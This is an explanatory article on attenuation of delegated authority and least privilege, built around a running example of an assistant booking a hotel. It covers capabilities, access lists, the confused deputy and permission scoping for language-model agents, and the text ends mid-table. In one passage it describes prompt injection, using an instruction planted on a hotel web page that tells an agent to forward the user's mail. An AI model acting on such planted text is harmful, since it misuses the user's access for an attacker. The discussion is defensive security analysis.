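# Attenuation of delegated authority and the principle of minimal necessary scope

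## Principals, delegates and grants

Attenuation of delegated authority means giving a delegate no more than a subset of the rights the delegator holds, and keeping any further delegation within that subset. The principle of minimal necessary scope also requires the subset to be as small as the task permits. People applied both ideas long before computers. For example, an employer applies them by giving a clerk the key to the stockroom but keeping the key to the safe. Computer security made the ideas precise, while agency law and the economics of delegation deal with much the same problem among people. In the last few years, researchers have turned to a new kind of delegate, software that uses a language model to act on someone's behalf.

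Ana is an employee who is allowed to read and write her own calendar, read and send mail from her work address, and charge up to €5,000 to a company card. She asks an assistant to book one hotel room in Lyon for a trip, for at most €600. In this example, the assistant is first a person and later a program.

### The basic terms

Ana is the *principal*, the person, organisation or program whose rights someone else will use. The assistant is the *delegate*, the person or program that acts for her. Lawyers call the delegate an "agent". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a definition written for juries, the agreement can be express or implied,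 spoken or written, so Ana's remark across a desk is normally enough. A program doesn't consent to anything, which is one reason to prefer "delegate" when referring to both people and software.

Computer scientists use "principal" more loosely than lawyers do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for what happens under them. By that definition, an assistant with its own account is a principal too. One person can also be several principals. For example, someone with access to valuable files might log in under another name for unrelated work, so that a mistake can't affect those files. This is an early application of "least privilege", the rule that a program or user should hold only the access the job needs. For delegation, the lawyers' usage is clearer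 because it distinguishes the party whose rights are at stake from the party using them.

A *permission* is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading the calendar or charging the card. *Authority* is everything a delegate can bring about with the permissions it holds, directly or through others. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the difference with two users, Alice and Bob, and a password file that only Alice has permission to read. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although he has no permission on it. His authority depends partly on settings (Alice may read the file, and Alice may talk to Bob) and partly on what Alice actually does. An administrator who looks only at the settings can therefore sometimes rule out Bob ever gaining access to the file, but can never confirm that he will gain it.

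The same thing happens on Ana's errand if the assistant may send mail from her address but has no access to the card. It can still write to a travel agency that keeps the card number on file, so its authority includes spending money even though its only permission is to send mail.

Lawyers and security engineers mean different things by "authority". In the American Law Institute's text, a delegate has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act in that way. An assistant who has Ana's card and books a €900 suite lacks actual authority to do so, but has authority in the security engineer's sense because the payment goes through. The hotel may still be able to hold Ana to the booking, because the law also recognises *apparent authority*, which rests on what an outsider reasonably believes, provided that the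 belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Attenuation changes authority in the engineer's sense, which is what the delegate can bring about.

A *grant* is the decision to give a delegate certain permissions under stated limits. Ana's grant covers one room, in Lyon, for at most €600. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat a grant for a task as part of the user's authority, which the organisation's policy limits in turn. They also warn that a permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. For example, permission to read Ana's calendar to find the dates doesn't allow the assistant to forward the calendar to the hotel.

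A *credential* is the token, key or document that a delegate uses to show that it holds a grant, and it may not match the grant. The company card, for example, is a credential that works up to €5,000. Ana's €600 limit exists only in her instruction and the assistant's memory, and the hotel's card terminal checks neither. If Ana had given the assistant a card number that stops working above €600, the credential would have enforced that limit, but it would still have paid for a room in Marseille, which the grant doesn't cover.

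### Acting for someone and acting as someone

In strict delegation, the assistant works under its own name with Ana's permission. If she lends it her login instead, that is *impersonation*.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives technical definitions of impersonation and delegation. OAuth is a common framework for letting one application use an account held with another, and the specification describes how a program trades one token (typically a signed packet of identity and access information) for another. When A impersonates B, whoever receives the token can't tell A from B within the rights the token covers. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is representing B. A delegation token typically names both the party whose rights are in use and the party using them.

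Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes the same pair in office mail. With the "Send on Behalf" permission, the hotel in Lyon would see that the assistant had written for Ana, because the message lists the assistant as the sender and Ana as the person it is from. With "Send As", both fields show Ana's name, so the hotel can't see that the assistant was involved. Ana can grant "Send on Behalf" for her own mailbox, but only an administrator can grant "Send As".

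How much a delegate can do is separate from whether it acts in its own name, as in delegation, or in the principal's, as in impersonation. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be limited to certain operations, to a few minutes or to a single use. By contrast, Microsoft warns that an application with its own token and an administrator's consent to send mail can send it as any user in the organisation.

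If Ana lends her assistant her password, the assistant gets access to her calendar, her mailbox and everything else her login opens. The logs usually record the assistant's actions as Ana's, and she has to change her password to end the access. If the assistant has a separate account, someone can remove its rights without affecting Ana's, and the logs show which of them made a booking.

### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

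A system also needs a record of who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder picture each protected resource behind a wall with one door and a guard, who must match something he knows against something the visitor has. There are two ways to arrange this.

The guard can hold a list of the people allowed in, called an *access list* (or access control list). The owner of the resource authorises a person by adding a name to the list. A shop clerk works this way when looking up a customer's name on a list of credit accounts, with a driving licence as proof of the name. Alternatively, the visitor can carry a ticket that opens this particular door. In computing, the ticket is called a *capability*, an unforgeable token that names a resource and is itself the proof of the right to use it. The owner authorises a person by handing over a ticket, and the guard does not check how the visitor got it.

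The guard with a list has to search it at every visit. Tickets need protection against forgery and some control over who passes them to whom, and they make it harder to establish afterwards who was accountable. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, most real systems combine the two, checking a list when people log in and then using temporary tickets for the actual work.

On paper the two records look interchangeable. Suppose that Ana lets the assistant read her calendar and spend €600:

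| | Calendar | Mail | Company card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write | read, send | charge up to €5,000 |
| Assistant | read | none | charge up to €600 |

Each column of this table (the "access matrix"), kept with its resource, is an access list, and each row, kept with its holder, is a set of capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished*, in which Miller, Yee and Shapiro openly advocate capabilities, argues that the matrix misleads people into thinking the two systems are equivalent, because it leaves out how the entries change and how the parties refer to one another. An access list has to name its users, which is awkward when they change every minute, so in practice such lists name stable things like user accounts. A program that Ana starts is then treated as Ana. In 2003, Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate holder of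 rights. Phones now keep separate permissions for each app, which narrows the gap somewhat, but a permission for an app is still much broader than a permission for one errand.

When a system treats a program as its user, the program has what Miller and colleagues call *ambient authority*, authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door without a key that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. On an ordinary Unix system, a program requests a file by giving only its name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the desktop systems of the time, it ran with all of the user's authority and could have searched her mail without breaking any rule.

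They trace the problem to the way people pass names to programs, which two Unix commands for copying a file illustrate. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. To turn those names into files, the program must be able to open any file the user might have named, so the least authority it needs is all of the user's authority over files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat` already open. The `cat` program normally still runs with all of the user's authority, but it no longer needs it. For Ana, the difference is roughly that between telling the assistant "use my company card, it's somewhere in my desk", which requires giving the assistant access to the desk, and handing over the card itself.

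Ambient authority and access lists often occur together, but they are distinct. A system could record rights by holder, as in the rows of the table, and still apply them automatically to whatever the holder requests. Requiring the holder to specify which right it is using removes ambient authority. This requirement matters most for a program that works for several parties at once and may use one party's rights to carry out another's request, a failure known as the "confused deputy".

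### When the delegate is a language model

The assistant could also be a program. A language model is software that produces text by predicting what comes next, and a *language-model agent* is software in which such a model chooses and calls tools to reach a goal. A *tool call* is a structured request, such as "charge card, €580, this hotel", which the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, often with a credential that is never included in the model's input. The software returns the result to the model as more text, and the model writes the next call, until the room is booked. Ana states only the goal. According to Zhou and Zhang, the main difference from conventional software is that a programmer fixes in advance which operations an ordinary program can call and when, while an agent works out its course of action as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever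 it has just read.

That mixture makes *prompt injection* possible. An attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a line on a hotel's web page with an instruction to forward the guest's recent mail to some address, and the model may act on it as if Ana had written it. The attacker doesn't need permission on Ana's mailbox if the agent has it. Zhou and Zhang require that a retrieved document may supply facts, but its contents must not gain authority merely by entering the agent's context. Prompt injection is still treated as an open problem. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, asked the public about controls against it as part of a consultation on how organisations should identify and authorise agents.

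### What Ana may do, what she granted and what she meant

Ana's own rights, the terms of her grant and her intent are three separate limits, and a booking can be within one but outside another. A €6,000 conference package is more than Ana may charge, so no grant of hers can cover it. The €900 suite is within her rights but outside the grant. A €580 room in Lyon for the wrong week is within the grant as she worded it, but clearly not what she meant. If the last decent room in the city costs €610, the grant excludes it, though Ana might well have approved it if asked.

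Software can check a request against Ana's own rights and against the grant if someone has recorded both in a form it can read. But most of her intent isn't recorded anywhere. She didn't mention the dates, the distance from her meeting or whether she wants to be able to cancel, and she would have thought it odd to list these for a colleague.

The law can leave this unstated because it makes the human delegate responsible for working it out. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent must act only within actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the moment of acting. That authority can lapse without any word from the principal if circumstances change so that the agent should conclude she would no longer agree. If the assistant hears that the Lyon meeting is off, the assistant loses the authority to book the room, even though the card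 still works.

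## What attenuation is

Attenuation is a relation between two sets of rights, or permissions. One set is everything Ana may do on the systems her errand involves, and the other is everything the assistant may do because of her grant. Ana has attenuated her authority if every right in the assistant's set is also in hers.

With the figures from her errand, the two sets are:

- Ana = {read calendar, write calendar, read mail, send mail} ∪ {charge €x to the card, for any x up to 5,000}
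- Assistant = {read calendar} ∪ {charge €x to the card, for any x up to 600}

The sign ∪ joins two sets. Everything in the assistant's set is also in Ana's, so the assistant's set is a subset of hers, written Assistant ⊆ Ana. If the grant also let the assistant open the payroll file, which Ana can't open, this condition would fail, however small the rest of the grant was. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft proposal for software agents, writes the condition as C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C is the set of all tool calls, including their arguments, that a token allows.

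The condition covers only rights that come through the grant. If the assistant also works for one of Ana's colleagues and can read his mail, that access comes from a separate grant, which is compared with the colleague's rights.

The subset relation only partially orders grants. A grant of nothing is below every other grant, and the assistant's grant is below Ana's own rights. But neither "read the calendar" nor "charge up to €600" is a subset of the other, so Ana can't use this order to determine which gives away less.

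When two limits apply at once, the delegate gets only what both allow, which is the intersection of the two sets (written ∩). Suppose that Ana's company lets assistants read calendars and mail, and charge up to €450 for a hotel. Then:

- Assistant ∩ Policy = {read calendar} ∪ {charge €x to the card, for any x up to 450}

Mail is excluded because Ana didn't grant it, and the ceiling falls to €450 because the company's limit is tighter than hers. The intersection is the largest set that lies within both limits.

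The rights of a running program can shrink in the same way. *Lecture 1, March 30* (Bishop, 2026), from a security course at UC Davis, gives an example. A main program has the right to delete both a temporary file and the file that contains the core of the operating system. It calls a helper procedure to get the name of a file to delete. The helper has rights only in a temporary area, but it returns the name of the system file. After the call, the running program keeps only the rights that both it and the helper had, so it can no longer delete the system file.

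### Equal or strictly smaller

Niyikiza lets a delegate pass on authority "equal or narrower" than its own. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, write that delegations along a chain "must progressively narrow in scope". Read literally, this rules out an equal grant.

Under both rules, no delegate ever gets more than Ana had. The rules differ when the whole job has to change hands. If the assistant falls ill and a colleague takes over the booking, the colleague needs exactly the same rights. Under a strict rule, the assistant would have to drop one of them, or Ana would have to include a spare right at the start for the assistant to drop later. The spare right would make the original grant wider than the job requires, which a strict rule is meant to prevent.

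A rule that each grant must be strictly narrower than the last limits how often people can pass on a finite list of rights, since each step removes at least one. It restricts amounts much less, because an assistant who may charge €600 can comply by letting a colleague charge €599.99. An earlier expiry date would also satisfy the rule, since Niyikiza counts a token with the same tools but a shorter life as more constrained than its parent. "Equal or narrower" is therefore the better definition. Whether a grant is as small as the task permits is a separate question, and a strictly narrower grant can fail that test as easily as an equal one.

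### From capabilities to a general principle

Niyikiza traces the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who introduced capabilities in a 1966 paper on machines that run several programs at once. A capability permits its holder to perform certain operations. A program can pass on a capability that permits fewer operations than its own, but it can't create one that permits more. In a 2006 dissertation, Mark Miller formalised attenuation for programs built from objects that pass capabilities to one another.

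Bishop, who also wrote the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, states the rule without reference to capabilities, so it applies to access lists as well as tickets. His "principle of attenuation of privilege" is that subjects (the active parties, such as users and running programs) can't increase their rights or give away rights they don't have. The principle doesn't settle whether a subject may pass on a right it does have. Some systems control that with a "copy flag", a mark on a right that lets the holder give it to others. In such a system, an assistant whose right to read a calendar has no copy flag can't give that right to anyone, although doing so wouldn't break the principle.

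### Whether a right can leak

Without a rule of this kind, it can be impossible to work out where rights will end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* for a simple model, made up of an access matrix like the one for Ana and her assistant and a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a series of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In the paper's example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. He then uses a command available to owners to give Joe the rights to execute Code and read Data.

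A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. The system is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands starting from the current matrix can leak it. Harrison and colleagues showed that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide it for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. UC Davis' *April 1, 2026 Outline* (2026) summarises the proof, in which the matrix represents the tape and the commands represent the machine's moves. If the right in question appears only when the machine halts, an algorithm for safety would also decide whether any given machine halts, and no algorithm can do that. The difficulty comes from allowing any command at all, such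 as "if X has this right over Y, give Z that one", because with enough commands like this, the rules for passing on rights become a programming language.

The result still allows safety to be decided for particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the fact that no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have proved particular grammars unambiguous. They give an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but concede that such systems are "not terribly realistic". In the same year, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of Bishop's textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands;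 one error was in the proof of how hard the single-operation case is, and the other was in an argument linking two versions of the safety question.

Tripunitara and Li also give an example that shows what a rule of non-increase achieves. Alice owns a file, but nobody has the right to read it. The only command that can add a read right requires the giver to own the file and already have the read right. Nobody can therefore make the first grant, so no sequence of commands can ever produce a reader. The command and the starting matrix are enough to prove this.

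That command checks two conditions, ownership and possession. According to the UC Davis outline, safety is undecidable for systems whose commands check up to two conditions, even if nothing can be deleted. So attenuation doesn't move a system into a class whose safety a general algorithm can decide, but it does make such an algorithm unnecessary for determining whether a right that nobody holds can appear.

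The rule doesn't determine who ends up with a right. If Alice had the read right, she could give it to any other subject. The rule also doesn't stop people from gaining rights over new things. In the same example, the right to own leaks immediately, because Alice can create a second file and become its owner. The bound is still useful for Ana's errand. If all the card rights come from her and every grant is attenuated, no assistant's assistant can make a single charge above €5,000, however many times the grant is passed on.

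### Checking that one grant is narrower

The bound holds only if someone can check each grant against the one above it. This is easy for finite lists, where a list of two approved hotels is narrower than a list of five if both hotels are among the five. Ranges are just as simple, since "up to €600" lies within "up to €5,000". For folders, the checker compares the beginning of the path, so `/travel/lyon` lies within `/travel`. The checker has to resolve any shortcuts first, because `/travel/../payroll` begins with `/travel` but leads to `/payroll`.

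Limits of different kinds are harder to compare. Suppose Ana may book Hotel A or Hotel B, and she limits the assistant to "any hotel except C". If A, B and C are the only hotels in Lyon, the two limits are identical. But the checker would need that information to compare them, and if a fourth hotel opened, the assistant's limit would become wider than Ana's. Niyikiza requires the checker to reject this pairing, along with every other pairing for which the draft has no explicit rule. This blocks some legitimate grants, but it prevents the checker from approving a wider grant based on a guess.

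Niyikiza also distinguishes deciding whether a policy allows a particular request from deciding whether one policy is at least as restrictive as another, which involves every possible request, usually an infinite number. If people can write their limits as arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether one program accepts only what another accepts. Limits in ordinary language pose a similar problem. A person can judge whether a particular room is "decent", but nobody can prove that what the assistant understands by "decent and quiet" lies within what Ana understands by "decent".

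A system can avoid the comparison by keeping both limits and requiring every request to pass both. The resulting authority is the intersection of the two limits, so it can't be wider than the original grant, whatever the added test allows. Macaroons, a token format in which each holder can add further tests, work this way. But nobody may know in advance how much authority is left. Two tests that look reasonable can conflict, and the assistant finds out only when every booking fails.

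### Revocation, transfer and sandboxing

Three other controls look similar to attenuation. *Revocation* takes away a right after the grant. In Harrison and colleagues' example, an owner can delete another user's right to a file at any time. Attenuation limits how much the delegate gets, and either can occur without the other. If Ana gives the assistant €600 in cash, the grant is narrow but hard to take back once the assistant has spent the money. If she lends the assistant a password, the grant is very wide, but she can still end it.

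In a *transfer*, the giver loses the right. One command in Tripunitara and Li's example makes someone else the owner of a file and removes the previous owner's ownership. Ana, however, can still use her card rights after she delegates them. Writers on delegation often use "transfer" more loosely. For example, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", and Ibrahim and Li start from contract law, in which a duty passes to the delegate. Neither usage makes clear whether the delegator keeps her rights, so a specification has to state it.

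*Sandboxing* confines a program to a limited environment, such as one folder with no network connection. The person who builds the sandbox chooses the limits, which needn't depend on the rights of the person who runs the program. A sandbox can even contain a file that the person running the program isn't allowed to read. Attenuation, by contrast, is always defined by the delegate's authority relative to that of a particular delegator. The two work well together, as in Bishop's helper procedure, where the procedure's own limits and those of its caller both apply.

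### Owners and appointments

Owners are the usual exception to the principle. When Sam creates Code, the matrix shows only that he owns it. He then gives Joe the right to execute it, which Sam's own row never contains. The command checks whether Sam is the owner, but not whether he has that right himself. Bishop notes that systems usually ignore attenuation for owners because the rule would achieve nothing, since Sam could give himself the right, pass it to Joe and then delete his own copy.

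The definition still holds if we compare Joe's rights with Sam's authority, meaning every right Sam can give himself, rather than with the permissions Sam has now. This wider comparison is harmless when Sam owns a single file, but for an administrator who can give herself any right in the company, the rule forbids almost nothing, because every grant she could make is within her authority. A company that wants to limit its administrators has to limit what they can give themselves, for example by requiring a second person's approval.

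An appointee can hold powers the appointer lacks without violating attenuation, because an appointment doesn't delegate the appointer's own rights. A president who appoints judges, for example, can't decide a case. Lawyers distinguish between being free to do something and being able to change someone else's legal position. *Jurisprudence II 2020* (2020), a set of course materials from the University of Delhi's law faculty, expresses the first as "I may" and the second as "I can". The president can make someone a judge but may not judge. The judge's authority comes from the constitution, and the judge doesn't act on the president's behalf. The relevant comparison is therefore between the judge's authority and that of the body that created the office.

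The same arrangement is common in computing. A clerk in a hospital's personnel office adds a new doctor to the group that may read patient records, although the clerk can't read them herself. This is fine, because the doctor's rights lie within the hospital's. But if the clerk can also add herself to the group, she can read every record in the hospital with one extra step. Calling something an appointment is a good answer to the objection only if the appointer can't choose herself, and even then she might appoint a friend.

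### Programs with more rights than their callers

Many programs are useful because they can do things their callers can't. Bishop gives the example of a counter with two procedures, one with the right to increase it and the other with the right to decrease it. Their caller, the manager, has no right over the counter itself, but it can increase the counter by calling the first procedure. This is a simple case of *rights amplification*, in which a call runs with rights that the caller lacks.

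Amplification doesn't break the rule, because the procedure's right to change the counter came from whoever installed the procedure, not from the manager, and the installer presumably had that right to give. The manager's authority includes changing the counter, but only in the ways the installer built into the procedure. The installer has attenuated a wide right (to write anything to the counter) by wrapping it in a program that offers a narrower one.

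This also shows that intersection isn't the right rule for every call. If the procedure kept only the rights it shared with the manager, it would have none over the counter and could never change it. Such a service has to keep its own rights while it works for someone who doesn't have them. The danger is that a caller might get the service to use those rights for something the installer never intended.

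*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file for debugging output. The company also wanted it to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. That included BILL, which held the billing records. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to BILL, and the billing records were lost.

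Both grants in this story pass the test. The user gave the compiler no right that the user lacked, and the engineers were entitled to let it write in SYSX. Yet the user destroyed a file they had no right to touch. The compiler had authority from two sources and, as Hardy puts it, "no way to keep them apart".

A narrower licence would have solved only part of the problem. If the compiler's licence had covered only STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Intersecting the compiler's rights with the user's would also have failed, because ordinary users couldn't write to STAT, so the compiler couldn't have recorded statistics there. In a single run, the compiler needs its own rights to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging file.

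The engineers first added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" and declare which authority it was using. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection.

Hardy's answer uses capabilities. When the engineers install the compiler, they give it a capability for STAT. The user provides a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. Since a capability also names its file, the compiler writes debugging output to the file named by the user's capability. A user who has no capability for BILL can't provide one. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file first and passes the open file to the compiler.

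This answer assumes that the program has no other route to the files. If the compiler can still open files by name with its old licence, a user can still give it the name BILL. The Texas slides therefore require that no ambient authority remain and that the launcher have a limited task and limited authority. Otherwise, the confusion could move to the launcher. Hardy argues further that capabilities must be the foundation of the whole system, because systems that added them to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. He had an interest in this conclusion, since he worked for the company that built KeyKOS, a system founded on capabilities, but the point about leftover licences holds regardless.

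The answer also assumes that the program uses the right capability for each request. For the compiler, this only requires correct programming, because separate lines of its code already wrote the statistics and the debugging output. It lacked only a way to indicate to the operating system which kind of output each write was for. Niyikiza applies the same pattern to language-model agents by having the caller pass a token that specifies both the tool and the permitted arguments. But an agent that holds one token for Ana's mailbox and another for a hotel's booking form chooses between them based on the text it has read, rather than through fixed lines of code, which leaves it open to prompt injection.

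## What "minimal necessary scope" means

If Ana gave the assistant every right she holds, the grant would still count as attenuated. The principle of minimal necessary scope rules out such a grant, because booking one room in Lyon doesn't require €5,000 or write access to her calendar. In computer security, the principle is usually called "least privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

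Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a program with few privileges can do only limited damage through an accident or error. Limiting privileges also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The military rule of "need-to-know" is one example of the principle. They offered least privilege and the seven other design principles they listed with it as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that the violation doesn't matter.

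Their sentence leaves a lot open as a definition. The least set of privileges depends on what counts as a job and as a privilege, and on how the delegate does the work. The definition also assumes that there is one least set, which is sometimes false.

### A post, a task or a step

Saltzer and Schroeder's own example of limited authority is an airline's reservation agent, who may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The airline may not want him to print the full list of passengers, so that a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. The job here is a post that someone may hold for years. Ana's errand takes an afternoon, and each step of it takes a few minutes:

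| Unit of work | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| The post (Ana's assistant, all year) | read and write the calendar, read and send mail, pay for whatever trips come up |
| The task (the room in Lyon) | read the calendar for that week, charge up to €600 once |
| The step of finding the dates | read the calendar for that week |
| The step of paying | charge one hotel the agreed price, once |

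A smaller unit leaves fewer unused rights at any moment, but someone has to make and end more grants. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) criticises sandboxes that fix a program's rights at launch, since the least authority a program needs changes as it runs. The paper considers it little better to let the user add rights one by one, because security dialogs then interrupt her constantly. It argues for granting authority "just-in-time" as part of something the user does anyway, such as naming the file she wants copied.

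Checking each call doesn't ensure that a grant stays minimal over the whole task. *CreepScope* (2026) treats the authorisation of each call and least privilege over a whole lifecycle as different properties. If the assistant keeps its access to the calendar after finding the dates, every call it makes may still be necessary, but it holds a right it no longer needs for the rest of the afternoon. Anyone who takes control of the assistant during that time also gains access to the calendar.

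A unit of work can also be too wide in several ways at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to define least privilege for a language-model agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has selected, the arguments of the call, the amount of data the tool returns, and the authority a sub-agent receives. If Ana's agent correctly calls a calendar tool to find the dates, but the tool returns her whole year, the agent now has eleven months of appointments that it could leak. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed way to score such mechanisms. If wrongly refused requests were not counted, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The paper recommends counting them, along with delays, the burden on users and the attacks prevented.

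### Permissions held and effects caused

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the fewest permissions or the least authority, and argue that the difference is enormous. They call the second reading the "principle of least authority".

An assistant with fewer permissions than another can have far more authority. Suppose one assistant has permission only to read Ana's email, while another has permission to read her calendar, check one hotel's availability and spend up to €600 there. Many websites will send a password-reset link to the email address on file when anyone asks for one. The first assistant can therefore request a link for Ana's account at a travel agency, open it from her mailbox, and make any booking with the card saved there.

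If the agency phones Ana before charging more than €300, the first assistant has less authority, even though nobody has changed a permission. An analysis based only on permissions doesn't account for this because, as Miller and Shapiro observe, it implicitly treats every program as hostile. The resulting bound on authority is safe but often much too wide, and knowing how some of the programs behave can tighten it.

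To use that tighter bound, Ana would need to know the agency's procedures, which the agency can change without telling her. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro make a more general argument that allocating least authority across a whole system would require one party to understand the duties of every component, and no party does. They borrow this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that people can coordinate their plans only through local knowledge. An administrator can at least read a list of permissions, which helps explain why the tools described below minimise permissions. Permissions are a proxy for what Ana cares about, and the mailbox example shows that they can be a poor one.

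### Need depends on the plan

Even with the task fixed, what the assistant needs depends on how it goes about the work. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They write the problem as finding a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G.

Here g is the goal, q is a quality threshold, and Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that reach the goal at that quality or better. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set available under the current grant.

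For Ana, g is a room in Lyon for at most €600, and q might be "within walking distance of the meeting". Suppose that the assistant finds two plans that meet this standard:

- **Direct:** read the calendar for the dates, choose a hotel on its public website and pay by card. A(direct) = {read calendar} ∪ {charge €x to the card, for any x up to 600}
- **Agency:** read the calendar for the dates, look up Ana's customer number in her old mail and write to the travel agency, which books the room and bills the company. A(agency) = {read calendar, read mail, send mail}

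Ana's grant G allows the assistant to read the calendar and charge up to €600. The direct plan fits within the grant, but the agency plan doesn't, because it needs access to her mail. The assistant should therefore book directly.

Now suppose the assistant had considered only the agency plan and asked Ana for the permissions it lacked. The plan would need every permission in the request, because it fails without the customer number or the message to the agency. An exact test of least privilege applied to that plan would therefore approve access to her whole mailbox. Zhou and Zhang's main point is that a plan can need a permission that the task doesn't, and a person who sees only one plan can't tell whether the task requires it.

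A principal who sets a higher quality threshold may have to grant more authority. If Ana also wants the company's negotiated rate, and only the agency can get it, the direct plan drops out of Π_q(g) and no remaining plan fits within the grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system then propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a lesser result or ask for clarification. Ana could allow access to her mail, give up the negotiated rate or supply the customer number herself.

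The condition A(π) ⊆ G tests whether a plan fits within the grant, but not whether it uses more access than it needs. If Ana had granted all her rights, both plans would pass. Zhou and Zhang therefore add that planners should choose among the plans that fit by considering the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each one requires. Planners often lack the information to do this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes agents' frequent choice of over-privileged tools to systems that enforce privilege when a call runs but don't represent it during planning.

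Some plans still cannot be ranked by their permissions. The direct plan needs the card and the agency plan needs the mailbox, so neither plan's permissions include all of the other's. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang recommend presenting the adequate plans and what each would expose.

### When there is no single least grant

A grant is *minimal* for a task if it is enough for the task and no strictly smaller grant is. It is the *minimum* if it is enough and lies within every other grant that is enough. Every minimum grant is minimal, but the converse does not always hold.

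Suppose the assistant only has to look up Ana's dates, and the company's software offers two ready-made permissions. One allows reading everything in her account, including mail. The other allows reading and changing calendars but nothing else. Either is enough, and the software offers nothing smaller, so both are minimal. There is no minimum, because neither contains the other.

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. Google's tables list 23,852 methods (operations that a program can request) across 517 programming interfaces, with the permissions that authorise each method. Where a method lists several permissions, any one of them is sufficient. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface to its office and administration services, and links 919 permissions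 to 22,305 operation entries, counted separately for three modes of access.

Xu compared grants by the operations they authorise, using the same subset test that defines attenuation. He then generated tasks from the tables. Some Google tasks contained every method for one type of resource, but most contained a few methods drawn at random from one programming interface. Each Microsoft task was a group of operations whose addresses began the same way. For each task, he computed every minimal grant.

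| Tasks | Number | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, application acting in its own right | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Random sets of two, three or five Google methods gave similar rates, from 3.4% to 4.0%. None of these tasks came from a working agent, as Xu acknowledges, so the figures describe the tables and don't predict how often an agent will encounter the problem. A request like Ana's may use only one or two of a resource's operations.

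The tenfold difference between the companies suggests that much depends on which permissions a vendor chooses to offer. If two different grants each cover every operation a task needs, the vendor could remove the conflict between them by offering a permission for only the operations they share. Giving every operation its own permission would remove all the conflicts that come from bundling, because any fixed list of operations would then have a unique minimum, the permissions for those operations. But it wouldn't settle the choice between plans that call for different operations, as Ana's two do.

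Competing minimal grants can be very different in size. A program can get permission to edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel through a grant that authorises 6 operations or one that authorises 265, and both are minimal. Nor does counting operations always settle the matter. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can use either of two permissions:

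| Permission | Methods authorised | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

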